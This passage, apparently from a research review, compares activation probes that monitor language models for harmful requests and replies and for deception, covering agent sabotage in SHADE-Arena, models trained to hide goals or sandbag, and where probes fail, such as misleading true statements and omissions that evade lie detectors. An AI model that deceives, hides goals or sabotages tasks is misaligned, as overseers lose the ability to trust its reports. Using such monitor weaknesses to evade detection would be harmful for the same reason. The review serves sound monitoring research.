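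The probes also reacted to individual words. They flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless XSTest prompts, which contain words like "kill", and switching to another layer or type of classifier didn't fix the problem. But when the researchers asked three of the models whether prompts were harmful, the models were right at least 96.5% of the time on every dataset. The probes had therefore learned something easier than the harm the models could recognise.

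Wang and colleagues conclude that this weakness is inherent to probing, but other results suggest that it comes more from the training data. Doda's last-token probes caught over 99% of AdvBench and at least 96% of HarmBench, although neither was in their training data. Llorente-Saguer's harm directions, which pool over all the tokens of a request, also worked on sources that were not used to build them. A developer can check for the problem by testing the probe on prompts from a new source and comparing it with a classifier that only counts words. If the word counter does as well, the test set is too easy to evaluate the probe.

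### Watching a reply for signs of harm

*AERIC* monitors replies for implicit harm, such as polite advice that gradually turns into unsafe medical guidance. At every token, it reduces the model's current activation to 128 numbers and computes three linear scores.

The hazard score, f, estimates whether harm is about to begin. Its training labels mark a position as positive if the harmful part of the reply starts there or within the next 16 tokens. The support score, c, is high when the reply is safe, supportive or calming, and a high score makes an alarm less likely. Without the support score, the monitor would tend to flag replies that are emotionally intense but appropriate.

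The prompt-relative score, r, measures how the reply has moved away from the prompt. AERIC subtracts a stored summary of the prompt's activations from the current activation and applies a linear probe to the difference. For each pair of a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt, training uses the penalty

penalty = max(0, 1 − r(unsafe reply) + r(safe reply))

If the unsafe reply scores 0.8 and the safe one 0.3, the penalty is 0.5. The penalty falls to zero once the unsafe reply scores at least 1 higher than the safe one. Both replies follow the same prompt, so the probe can't reduce the penalty by detecting a harmful request.

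The monitor combines the three scores and smooths the result over time:

g = f − αc + βr

new running score = 0.3 × g + 0.7 × old running score

The researchers chose the weights α > 0 and β ≥ 0 on development data. In one test, the alarm threshold was 1.39. If the running score is 1.0 and the next token has g = 2, the score rises to 1.3, which is still below the threshold. If the token after that also has g = 2, the score reaches 1.51 and sets off the alarm. A single odd token would need a very high score to set off the alarm alone. The exact smoothing weight had little effect on AUROC, which moved by at most 0.01 when the weight changed from 0.1 to 0.7.

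AERIC was tested on existing replies from DiaSafety, where a reply's safety often depends on the conversation, and from Harmful Advice. Its AUROC was 0.71 on DiaSafety and 0.86 on Harmful Advice with activations from Qwen3-8B, and 0.72 and 0.83 with a Gemma model. The best text monitors scored 0.69 and 0.82. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, so AERIC may not be more accurate, but its slowdown of 2.34% is far smaller than theirs.

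The support score helped most on Harmful Advice, where adding it to the hazard score raised the AUROC from 0.69 to 0.84. Using all three scores raised it to 0.86. On DiaSafety, each added score raised the AUROC by only about 0.015. For advice, recognising a safe reply seems as important as recognising a dangerous one.

The AUROC results use the running score at the end of the reply, and the smoothing rule gives the last ten tokens 97% of the weight. Those tokens' activations can contain information about everything earlier, but a short harmful passage in the middle may barely affect the final score. A service that checks the running score at every token would avoid this problem but might raise more false alarms.

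The researchers also instructed the models not to refuse openly harmful requests and measured how early AERIC raised an alarm. With Qwen3-8B on 320 HarmBench prompts, it did so within 64 tokens in 64% of cases and within the first eight tokens in 57.5%. Because the reply has barely begun after eight tokens, most of these alarms probably reflect the request, and a probe on the prompt could have raised them sooner. Doda's last-token probes caught a larger share of the HarmBench prompts before any reply began, although they used different thresholds and models.

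This test included only harmful requests, so it gives no false positive rate. The researchers had set the threshold on other data, where it flagged at most 10% of safe replies. That rate may not hold on ordinary traffic.

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) is not evidence for probing replies, because Mitra stated in November 2026 that errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results unsupported.

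### Setting an alarm on a growing reply

A monitor scores a prompt once but can score a reply hundreds of times, and each score is another chance of a false alarm. If each token had an independent 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, 39% of harmless 500-token replies would trigger at least one. Scores at neighbouring tokens are similar, so the real figure would be lower, but a developer still has to count false alarms per reply instead of per token.

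Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, describe a simple way to do this. They run the monitor over n harmless replies and count how many would set off an alarm at any point. They then choose the most sensitive threshold for which

(number of replies with a false alarm + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the false alarm rate they can accept

With 99 harmless replies and a 5% limit on false alarms, the threshold can allow at most four false alarms among those replies, since (4 + 1) / 100 = 5%. The limit then holds on average for new replies, provided they resemble the ones used to set the threshold. It would not hold if many chemists started using the model and the original sample contained no replies to chemists.

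Separate models produced the scores, but the rule also works for a probe. The rule controls false alarms but can't strengthen a weak signal. On one dataset, a model trained to detect harm token by token caught nearly all the harmful replies. Llama Guard, which had no such training, was tested on another dataset, where its detection rate stayed below 80%.

Even a good reply monitor lets some text through before it raises an alarm. *SentGuard* (2026), a text monitor that checks replies as the model writes them, needed 5% to 27% of the reply's tokens before its first alarm, depending on the dataset. If the service displays text immediately, the user sees that part before the alarm.

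### False alarms from technical terms

A biologist and an attacker may use the same vocabulary, which is a problem for probes that score a conversation token by token. In the token heatmaps in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025), high harm scores cluster on manipulative phrases and scam-related keywords.

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies this question in conversations about biological and chemical weapons. Its probes process both the user's and the assistant's text, and each training label applies to the whole exchange. Earlier probes of this kind were trained on many harmless technical conversations but still reacted to isolated terms, so the researchers changed how training combines the scores.

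The probe built by He and colleagues averages its scores over every run of 16 consecutive tokens. An earlier method gave most of the weight to the highest-scoring run. He and colleagues average the eight highest-scoring runs, so that a harmful verdict needs support from several of them. They also add a penalty when scores vary widely within a harmless exchange. They don't apply it to harmful exchanges, because evidence of harm may appear in separate places, such as an initial request and a later elaboration. When they applied the penalty to every exchange, detection often got worse.

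Requiring several runs doesn't prevent a decision based on one token. The runs overlap, so one token with an extreme score raises the average of 16 of them, and the eight highest can all contain that token. If its score is 32 and all the others are 0, each of those 16 runs averages 2, and so do the top eight. Part of the new rule's benefit must therefore come from its effect on the probe during training.

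The gains are largest when false alarms are rare. At a false positive rate of 1%, the new method improved the share of harmful exchanges caught by 35.55% relative to strong streaming probes. In a setting where the earlier method already had an AUROC of 0.974, the new method removed 31.2% of the remaining error, raising the AUROC to about 0.982. A monitor can therefore become much more useful on a busy service even when its AUROC rises by less than 0.01.

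The choice of activations mattered even more in the chemical tests. He and colleagues measured an AUROC that gives extra weight to low false positive rates. Reading the MLP output, instead of the residual stream that most probes use, raised this score by 6.6 to 12 points. The new training method raised it by about 2 to 3 points over the earlier one, and in Llama this gain was close to the variation between training runs.

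The probe still makes mistakes in long conversations between experts, where technical discussion can look like planning. Reading more of the reply doesn't necessarily fix this, because a legitimate answer to a biologist contains as many sensitive terms as the question.

### One detector for prompts and replies

Testing a single detector on both prompts and replies should allow a fairer comparison. Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) built such a detector, SIREN, in *LLM Safety From Within*. At each layer, SIREN averages the activations over all of a text's tokens and uses a linear probe to select the entries that best indicate harm. It then weights each layer by how well that layer's probe performed and passes the selected entries to a small neural network. It was trained on about 237,000 examples from seven datasets of prompts and replies.

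SIREN's average F1 across the seven datasets was 85.6 to 86.7, depending on which model supplied the activations. Text monitors built from the same models scored 70.7 to 83.4. Combining layers helped a great deal, since a probe on the best single layer reached only about 79.

Jiao and colleagues don't report separate averages for prompts and replies, but some of the datasets contain mainly one or the other. The table shows SIREN's scores with activations from Qwen3-4B.

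| Dataset | What the labels mainly cover | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | User inputs | 83.5 |
| OpenAI Moderation | User inputs | 91.2 |
| BeaverTails | Replies | 84.3 |
| SafeRLHF | Replies | 93.2 |

The scores differ more within prompts and within replies than between the two, so neither has a clear advantage here. However, the datasets also differ in how they define harm and how difficult their examples are. A better test would label both the request and the reply in the same exchanges and compare the detector's scores on each.

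SIREN also worked on text unlike its training data. On reasoning that three other models wrote in response to harmful prompts, it beat the text monitors by an average of 11.2 F1 points among the larger models. Jiao and colleagues then applied it to reasoning token by token, without further training, by averaging activations over the text so far. It caught more of the harmful passages than a text monitor designed for token-by-token detection. But this test used only reasoning that contained harm, so a detector that raised too many false alarms could also have done well.

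In these tests, SIREN's underlying model read existing text instead of generating it. The results therefore support using one detector for both prompts and finished replies, but they are weaker evidence about how well that detector would work on a model's activations while the model is writing.

Jiao and colleagues suggest changing the threshold as the text progresses, so that a monitor tolerates high scores in early reasoning and becomes stricter as the model gets closer to its answer. They don't test the idea, but it makes sense because early reasoning often repeats the user's request, so a high score there may only reflect a harmless question about a sensitive topic. A high score in the answer is more likely to reflect help that the user is about to receive.

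### Two readings before the first word

The clearest evidence that probes on the prompt and probes on the reply catch different harmful exchanges comes from an unusual kind of model, the diffusion language model. It starts with a reply made entirely of blank positions and fills them in over many steps, instead of writing from left to right. Every position can draw on every other, so the model computes activations for the blank reply before it has chosen any words.

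In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) trained two linear classifiers on the same 2,048 requests, half of them harmful. One averages activations over the prompt and the other over the blank reply. Both had an AUROC above 0.98 on held-out requests from the training sources. The researchers then tested them on nine sets of harmful requests, most of them disguised, and measured how often the model still gave a harmful reply.

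The next table gives results for LLaDA-8B, the main model in the study. Of the nine sets, it includes DIJA and PAIR because the classifiers differ most on them.

| Monitor | Harmful replies, average of nine sets | Harmful replies, DIJA | Harmful replies, PAIR | XSTest prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 97.1% | 100.0% | 12.2% |
| Prompt classifier | 11.3% | 63.4% | 1.7% | 12.2% |
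| Blank-reply classifier | 11.6% | 6.3% | 30.0% | 20.0% |
| Alarm from either one | 3.7% | 6.3% | 1.7% | 20.0% |
| Weighted average of the two | 3.3% | 8.6% | 0.6% | 15.6% |

The two classifiers were almost equal on average, but each failed badly where the other did well. Blocking a request when either one flagged it cut harmful replies by about two-thirds compared with the better classifier alone, but kept all the extra refusals that the blank-reply classifier caused on XSTest. A weighted average of the two scores with a single threshold gave fewer harmful replies overall. It also avoided about half of the extra refusals, because a mildly high score from one classifier was no longer enough to block a request.

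The benefit of combining the prompt and blank-reply classifiers varied between models. In Dream-7B, 20.3% of replies were still harmful with the prompt classifier, 32.4% with the blank-reply classifier and 13.2% with their weighted average. On one set of requests, the average still let through 87%, so both classifiers can miss the same requests.

Probes at the end of the prompt tend to detect whether an ordinary chat model is about to refuse, but the blank-reply classifier mostly tracked harm. Hazimeh and colleagues compared its scores with the model's behaviour. The median score was 0.998 for harmful requests that the model answered and 0.008 for harmless ones that it refused. However, there were only 22 harmless refusals, and a few had high scores, so an upcoming refusal may contribute to the score in some cases.

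Both readings come before the model has written anything, so this experiment compares positions rather than comparing reading with writing. An ordinary model has no activations for its reply until it starts producing one. To get two views of the same exchange in such a model, a developer has to combine different prompt positions or wait for the first few tokens of the reply. This study doesn't show whether either pair would complement each other as well as the two readings here do.

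In a diffusion model, the blank positions after the prompt can also change the prompt's activations, which causal attention keeps fixed in an ordinary model. When Hazimeh and colleagues trained the prompt classifier on activations computed with the blanks in place, the average rate of harmful replies rose from 11.3% to 17.6%. They got their best results by running the prompt through the model separately, which requires one extra pass before generation begins.

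## Where should a deception probe look: the prompt, the answer or a follow-up question?

A deception probe works best once the model has answered. The prompt may show that a model has a reason to lie, but not whether it will. Probes that average over the answer detect many lies that a model tells on instruction, but they often fail on other kinds. The strongest published results come from adding a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" after the answer and reading the activations over a forced "Yes" or "No". This method is very good at detecting sabotage by AI agents. On models trained to hide a goal, it does no better than comparing the probability the model assigns to each reply, and it usually misses more than half of the lies when false alarms must be rare.

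### What makes a statement a lie

Whether a statement is a lie depends on what the speaker believes, whereas a request for bomb-making instructions is harmful whichever model receives it. Suppose two models deny, in the same words, that they favour a certain cloud provider. The denial is true for one model, but the other learned in training to promote that provider and knows it does so, which makes its denial a lie. A reader couldn't tell from the text alone which model was lying.

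To label lies, researchers therefore need evidence of what a model believes. Liars' Bench, a 2025 collection of honest and dishonest replies, uses the model's own answers as evidence. According to EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, the model answers a question several times without pressure to lie, and a consistent answer counts as its belief. A later reply that contradicts this belief counts as a lie.

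These labels can be wrong. In one part of Liars' Bench, models answer questions about hazardous subjects correctly in a harmless setting and incorrectly in a harmful one. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) had another model check the answer key for the replies from Llama-3.3-70B. It disagreed with the key in 34% of the cases labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest, so some of the replies labelled as lies may have been correct.

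A model trained to lie may not actually be lying. If it was trained to say that the sky is green, it might have come to believe it, or might have learned the sentence as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute reviewed seven families of such models and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they supposedly lied about.

They then trained 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some of these models assume that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. To check that the belief was real, the researchers gave the models tasks that depend on it indirectly, such as translating "I was very pleased" into French, where the adjective changes with the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on the trained belief in 60% of such cases for the older Qwen version and 78% for the newer one. This is fairly good evidence, but proving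 that a model holds a hidden belief is itself a form of lie detection, so researchers can test probes only on lies that some other method can already expose.

The prompt is a poor place to look for a lie because the model hasn't asserted anything yet. Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe predicted misbehaviour from the prompt, but that model had been trained to misbehave in response to one trigger. Most deception probes read the answer instead.

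### Averaging over the answer

The usual starting point is a set of linear probes that Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published in 2025. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the training method, which Bajwa and Poesio's deception pairs also follow. The model is instructed to be either honest or deceptive, then forced to produce the same statement in both cases. The probe learns to tell which instruction the model received from its activations over that statement.

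The developer wants to find a direction for the intention to deceive, so they cut off the end of each statement. The probe gets "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the sentence true or false, so it can't succeed by detecting falsehood. To score a real reply, the probe averages over all the reply's tokens except the reasoning.

Apollo's probes had AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on Llama-3.3-70B. The tests included a model that concealed insider trading and one that deliberately did badly on an exam (sandbagging).

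The share of lies caught at a fixed false positive rate is less reliable. Apollo reported that its probe caught 96% of lies in role-playing scenarios, but Cooney and colleagues could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The threshold was supposed to flag 1% of harmless replies, but the code set it using individual tokens pooled across all the replies. When they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of lies.

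A made-up example shows how such an error can matter. Ninety harmless replies have 200 tokens each, and every token scores 0.1. Ten other harmless replies have five tokens each, and every token scores 0.9. A threshold just above 0.1 is higher than more than 99% of the token scores, because nearly all the tokens come from the long replies. But it flags all ten short replies, so the false positive rate is 10%. This error doesn't affect Apollo's AUROCs, because AUROC doesn't use a threshold.

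Probes also raise false alarms on text that differs from their test data. Natarajan and colleagues found that a probe built with Apollo's default instructions flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In another case, a customer asked a model instructed to protect Boeing's reputation whether the company had known about software faults before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe scored the answer as deceptive. The researchers suggest that the probe may react when a model tells the truth in a role that calls for a lie.

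This fits the probe's result on one part of MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to contradict their beliefs. Its AUROC there was 0.374, so it tended to rank honest replies as more deceptive than lies. The model was Gemma 2 9B, much smaller than the one Apollo used, which may explain some of the difference.

### How much the choice of tokens matters

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma to find out which design choices matter most. They varied the pair of instructions, the factual statements, the layer and which tokens they used. The token options included the first five tokens of the reply, the first ten, all but the last five, and the chat-template tokens alone.

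The pair of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the choice of tokens explained only 0.6%. The layer and the statements explained less than 3% each. Results for Llama-3.3-70B were similar, with 71.0% for the instructions and 0.3% for the tokens. These shares depend on how widely the researchers, who tried many instructions but only five token rules, varied each factor. Still, a developer with an Apollo-style probe would probably gain more from rewriting the instructions than from moving the probe within the reply.

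Better instructions helped to a limited extent. Across ten test sets, the default instruction pair had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single replacement raised it to 0.721. Choosing the best pair for each test set gave 0.797, but this required the test labels, which a developer wouldn't have in advance. Knowing what kind of deception to expect also helped, though not reliably. When the researchers built new test sets for 16 known types of deception, the probe designed for each type beat the default in 12 cases and ranked among the top three in eight.

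The choice of tokens can matter much more when a probe moves to text in a different format. The evidence comes from small experiments that a researcher posted to a forum in 2026, using Apollo's transcripts and open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Probes had average AUROCs of about 0.9 on new examples from their own dataset and 0.468 on other datasets. Probes trained on role-playing and tested on sandbagging had AUROCs between 0.157 and 0.273, which means they usually rated honest examples as more deceptive than deceptive ones.

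In a follow-up on one model with 3 billion parameters, averaging over the whole reply gave an AUROC of 0.221 on the sandbagging set, while averaging over the last four tokens gave 0.577. Neither method worked well. The whole-reply average may have picked up a difference in format, because the role-playing replies are free dialogue and the sandbagging replies are mostly structured answers to multiple-choice questions. A larger model had written all the text.

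EleutherAI also found reversed rankings when it tested five linear probes on many kinds of deception. Each probe ranked at least one unfamiliar dataset significantly the wrong way round. To fix this by reversing the scores, a developer would first need labelled lies of the new kind.

### Asking a question after the answer

A follow-up question such as "Did you lie?" gives the probe a standard place to look, because the reply is always a single word, while answers vary in length, subject and format. By the time the model replies, it has also processed everything it said.

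Cooney and colleagues built a probe called Did-You-Lie for this position. They told a model to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it, and asked it which country a city was in. They then asked whether it had lied and trained the probe on the activation at its "yes" or "no". Two other wordings of the follow-up question, about honesty and truthfulness, worked slightly less well.

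They compared it with an Apollo-style probe and with an older method that doesn't use activations. The older method uses 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the possible lie and feeds the model's probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" into a classifier. They tested all three detectors on lies the model told on instruction and lies it had learned to tell in training.

The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies the detector catches and the share of honest replies it doesn't flag. Random guessing would score 0.5.

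| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe, averaged over the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Every detector did much worse on trained lies, but part of the drop in balanced accuracy comes from the threshold. The researchers set each threshold to flag 1% of ordinary replies, which seems to have been too strict for the trained lies. A detector that catches 5% of lies and passes 99% of honest replies has a balanced accuracy of 0.52, even if it ranks most lies above most honest replies. The two probes did equally well on the trained lies by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

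To find the cause of the rest of the drop, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model written instructions to hide its belief about the user's gender. The Apollo-style probe's balanced accuracy was only 0.50 on these lies too, so it failed on this kind of lie even when the model hadn't been trained to tell it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed lies, which suggests that the probe's drop came from training the model to lie.

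In a lie-detection contest in July 2026, the performance of the organisers' baseline probes depended far more on the model and the type of lie than on whether the probe read the answer or the follow-up. EleutherAI, which competed, published results for these probes on three models and two datasets. The average AUROC was 0.644 for a mean-pooled probe, 0.632 for a follow-up probe and 0.565 for a Did-You-Lie probe. On the easier dataset, all three probes did well with Qwen (0.950, 0.989 and 0.854) and were close to chance with Nvidia's Nemotron (0.475 to 0.491).

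### FIBS and the forced reply

More and better training data might fix this. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) released Falsehoods in Broad Settings (FIBS), a set of 163,016 transcripts for training deception probes. The probes are meant to detect statements the model believes to be false. Nearly all the deceptive examples contradict something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact, so the researchers can label the transcripts without investigating each model's beliefs.

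About three-quarters of the transcripts add a follow-up question to an existing conversation and force the reply. If the question is "Did you answer accurately?", there are four possibilities.

| Earlier answer | Forced reply | Label of the forced reply |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | Honest |
| Honest | No | Deceptive |
| Deceptive | Yes | Deceptive |
| Deceptive | No | Honest |

This design rules out two shortcuts. A probe that recognises only the word "Yes" gets half the cases right, and so does one that recognises only a lie in the earlier answer. To do better, a probe has to combine the reply with what came before it.

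The remaining transcripts include deception games, instructions to lie and false reports about tool use. Nearly all the text is off-policy for the probed models because other models or scripts wrote it. The researchers balanced honest and deceptive examples within the dataset and estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

To use the probe, a monitor adds a follow-up question to a finished answer and runs the model over it twice, once with "Yes" forced and once with "No". The probe scores both versions, and the monitor subtracts one score from the other:

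contrast = score of the reply that would be a lie − score of the other reply

If a model has lied, answering "Yes" to "Did you respond truthfully?" would be another lie. Suppose the probe gives "Yes" a deception score of 0.7 and "No" a score of 0.2. Subtracting the second score from the first gives a contrast of 0.5, which suggests that the earlier answer was a lie. After an honest answer, the scores might be 0.3 and 0.6, for a contrast of −0.3. If the subject of the conversation raises both scores by 0.2, the contrast stays the same, so a probe that reacts to talk about deception is less likely to cause a false alarm.

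The model never chooses either word, so the serving software processes the question and the forced reply as input. Their activations still depend on everything the model wrote before, so this position is not purely reading or writing. The monitor has to process only a few extra tokens each time if it can reuse the conversation's stored keys and values.

### Catching sabotage by agents

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested their probes on SHADE-Arena, in which an agent carries out an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one. After each tool call, they added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the two forced replies, where this time "No" is the lie. The probe's input doesn't include the tool's result, so a service could run this check before executing the call.

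The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor that saw the agent's actions but not its reasoning. On BashArena, a similar test in which agents administer computer systems, the scores were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap is wider when false alarms must be rare. With the largest Qwen model as the agent and a false positive rate of 1%, the best probe flagged a larger share of the steps after sabotage began than a text monitor based on Kimi K3, a large open model. The difference was 25 to 28 percentage points.

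The agents' system prompt contained the secret task. The text monitors didn't see this prompt, but the agents' activations could reflect it, which gave the probes an advantage they might not have in real use. The scoring limits this advantage because it counts the steps before an agent starts its secret task as harmless, so a probe that detected only the instruction would raise false alarms on those steps. The result is still stronger evidence about agents that follow a hidden instruction than about agents that develop a harmful plan themselves.

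With a follow-up question, it mattered less which tokens the probe read. On most of the larger models, a set of linear probes on the last token came within 0.05 AUROC of more complex probes that read the whole question and reply. Kimi K3 was the exception, with 0.89 for the linear probes and 0.98 for the complex ones. The wording of the question changed AUROC by up to 0.33 in the smallest Qwen model, but by no more than 0.06 in Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters.

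Performance on SHADE-Arena kept improving as training data was added, up to the full set of about 153,000 examples. Variety seems to have mattered less than quantity. At 39,000 examples, using all 28 kinds of transcript instead of 14 changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005.

### Denying a hidden goal

In the agent tests, the transcript shows what the agent did, but lies about a hidden goal are harder to detect because nothing in the conversation contradicts them. Hollinsworth and colleagues used seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained and made an eighth, which secretly recommends a fictional cloud provider called Bird Labs. They asked each model about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have, and kept the denials. They removed the model's reasoning before adding the follow-up question.

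The Bird Labs model is the best test because it promotes the company only when the system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. When it denies promoting the company, it is therefore lying to enterprise customers but telling free users the truth. With the threshold set for a 2% false positive rate, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to enterprise customers and 2% of those to free users. Both groups asked the same question, so the probe wasn't just reacting to the subject.

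Deception was harder to detect in the other models. The table shows the AUROC of the researchers' most complex probe and of a simpler method they call self-report, which compares the probabilities the model gives to "Yes" and "No" after the same follow-up question.

| Hidden behaviour | Probe | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Promotes Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Steers users away from harming animals | 0.94 | 0.92 |
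| Flatters Anthropic researchers | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Invents citations | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Promotes itself | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Assumes the user is a man | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| Assumes the user is a woman | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Does badly at maths in English | 0.63 | 0.72 |

Both methods had a median of 0.91. At a 2% false positive rate, the probe caught a median of 40% of the lies and self-report caught 39%. The activations therefore added little here beyond the model's output probabilities.

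One possible reason for the close match is that an honest model should assign a low probability to a false "No", and activations carry information about how probable a token is. Some of the contrast may simply reflect which reply the model was more likely to give. This can't be the whole explanation, because the probes did better than self-report in other tests. On false answers about subjects that are politically sensitive in China, every probe scored at least 0.98 on Qwen models with 9 billion or more parameters, while self-report ranged from 0.70 to 0.96 across the Qwen models.

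Self-report is also unreliable because some models falsely report hidden behaviours. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version of Llama-3.3-70B about four of the hidden behaviours in the table. It hadn't been trained in any of them, but 17.5% to 20% of its answers said it had them. For two Qwen models, the figure was at most 2.5%.

### Why the two studies disagree

Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes, while Hollinsworth and colleagues report good results on many of the same models. For a direct comparison, Hollinsworth and colleagues also ran their probe without a follow-up question, on the denial itself and with the model's reasoning left in place. Run this way, their probe had a median AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for the Did-You-Lie probe.

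Position can't explain this advantage, since the better probe used the answer and the weaker one used the follow-up question. The probe's design explains much of it. Simple linear probes trained on FIBS, each using one layer and one token, had medians between 0.74 and 0.86, depending on the layer. The more complex probe combines six layers and many tokens.

Several other differences could explain the rest of the gap. The Did-You-Lie probe was trained on lies about the locations of cities, a much narrower training set than FIBS. The two studies also used different honest examples, and Cooney and colleagues averaged over two versions of Qwen, while Hollinsworth and colleagues used only the newer one. The lies also came with reasoning that revealed the hidden goal, and the activations over the denial could reflect that reasoning. Without it, a probe on the denial might do worse.

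The Did-You-Lie probe's balanced accuracy of 0.65 makes the gap look larger than it is, because balanced accuracy also depends on the threshold. Both sets of results support using these probes to choose which models or conversations to investigate, but neither would justify declaring a model honest because a probe found nothing.

It is hard to decide what such a failure means. The FIBS probe's AUROC on the maths model's denials was only 0.63, but Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not really believe in that context that it has a hidden goal. In its reasoning, the model tends to write that it was trained to do badly, rather than that it does badly. A separate model that answers questions about activations also did worse at classifying these denials than any others.

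When the researchers placed a maths question and the model's own answer before the denial, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. They take this as a sign that the probe works once the model is aware of its behaviour. However, that answer was deliberately wrong, so the denial now contradicted the text, as in the probe's training data. Cooney and colleagues also found that their maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions, which suggests that the belief isn't fragile in maths. It may still be inactive when the model is asked about it in the abstract, and then a probe on the denial would have no lie to detect.

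### Asking about someone else's lie

A model's written answer to a follow-up question can also serve as the verdict. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, a project with Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained language models to answer whether they had lied. They did not use activation probes, but their results matter for probes because they tested whether learning from some kinds of lie helps with others.

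The researchers collected about 200,000 examples from 12 settings in which models contradicted their own stated beliefs, denied abilities they had, or gave false explanations for their answers. The models wrote these lies themselves, which should have avoided the problems of off-policy text. The researchers trained models from Google's Gemma 3 family on half the types of lie and tested them on the rest.

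Training raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar types of lie, but the models reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on new ones, barely better than an untrained model with a good prompt. Training in one setting helped in similar ones. Models that learned to detect false claims of being unable to draw with text characters also got better at detecting deliberately bad chess, but learning from factual lies didn't help with role-play. The models seem to have learned what each setting looked like.

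So off-policy training text can't be the only reason detectors fail on new kinds of lie. Poor labels may be another, since about 25% of them changed when a second model reviewed them with full information. Some of the models may also have had no access to the reason for their answer. In one setting, a star next to an option led a model to choose it, but the model gave a different reason for its choice. If the part of the computation that wrote the explanation had no information about the star's influence, the model was making up a reason rather than hiding one, and a probe would have no hidden belief to find.

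Before any training, models were better at judging whether "the AI" in a transcript had lied than at saying whether they had lied themselves. The researchers suggest that a model playing a role may stay in character when someone questions it directly. The basic third-person prompt also let the model explain its verdict and give a score out of 100, while the basic self-report prompt allowed only a one-letter answer, so asking in the third person may not explain the whole difference.

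EleutherAI's system in the July contest used a similar idea. It showed the model its own conversation as a transcript to audit, asked whether the final reply was accurate and honest, and compared the probabilities the model assigned to "no" and "yes". Adding this signal, and a linear probe in a few cases, to a text monitor raised the average AUROC from 0.926 to 0.945. Probing activations after a third-person question would be a natural next experiment.

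### Deception that contains no lie

A model can deceive without saying anything false. In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) gives an example from an American court case. A lawyer asked Mr Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had once had one in Zurich. That was true, but it implied that he had never had a personal account, which was false.

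Berger tested whether language models could mislead by choosing true statements. Each of 97 questions came with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading truth. For instance, when asked what a hippopotamus eats, a model could choose a true remark about what African predators hunt. After seeing two examples, Gemma-2-9B chose the misleading truth 74 times, Llama-3.1-8B 67 times and Mistral-7B 22 times.

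Berger then trained two probes to separate true statements from false ones, one on single statements and the other on the same statements presented as answers to questions. The table shows how often each probe flagged the three kinds of answer.

| Model and training text | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, single statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama, dialogue | 84% | 74% | 7% |
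| Gemma, single statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, dialogue | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral, single statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, dialogue | 65% | 82% | 19% |

Training on dialogue helped the probes catch misleading truths in all three models and reduced false alarms. Berger suggests that these probes may have learned something about deceptiveness as well as truth. They may also have learned to detect answers that don't fit the question, since many of the misleading truths avoid the question. That would explain why the Mistral probe flagged misleading truths more often than lies. A probe that relied on this mismatch would miss misleading answers that seemed relevant and flag honest changes of subject.

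A follow-up question can help by turning an omission into a statement. An agent that carries out a secret task may never say anything false, but a forced "No" to "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" is false. The SHADE-Arena results show that a probe can detect this.

But a follow-up question has to target what the model left out. Mr Bronston could have answered "Yes" to "Did you respond truthfully?" without lying, so comparing the two replies might reveal nothing. "Have you ever had a personal account there?" would have exposed him, but the lawyer would have needed to suspect a personal account to ask it. In long agentic tasks, as EleutherAI notes, deception may consist of omissions and slanted reports that contain no false claim, and a developer may not know which question to ask.

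## What do activations add to reading the chain of thought?

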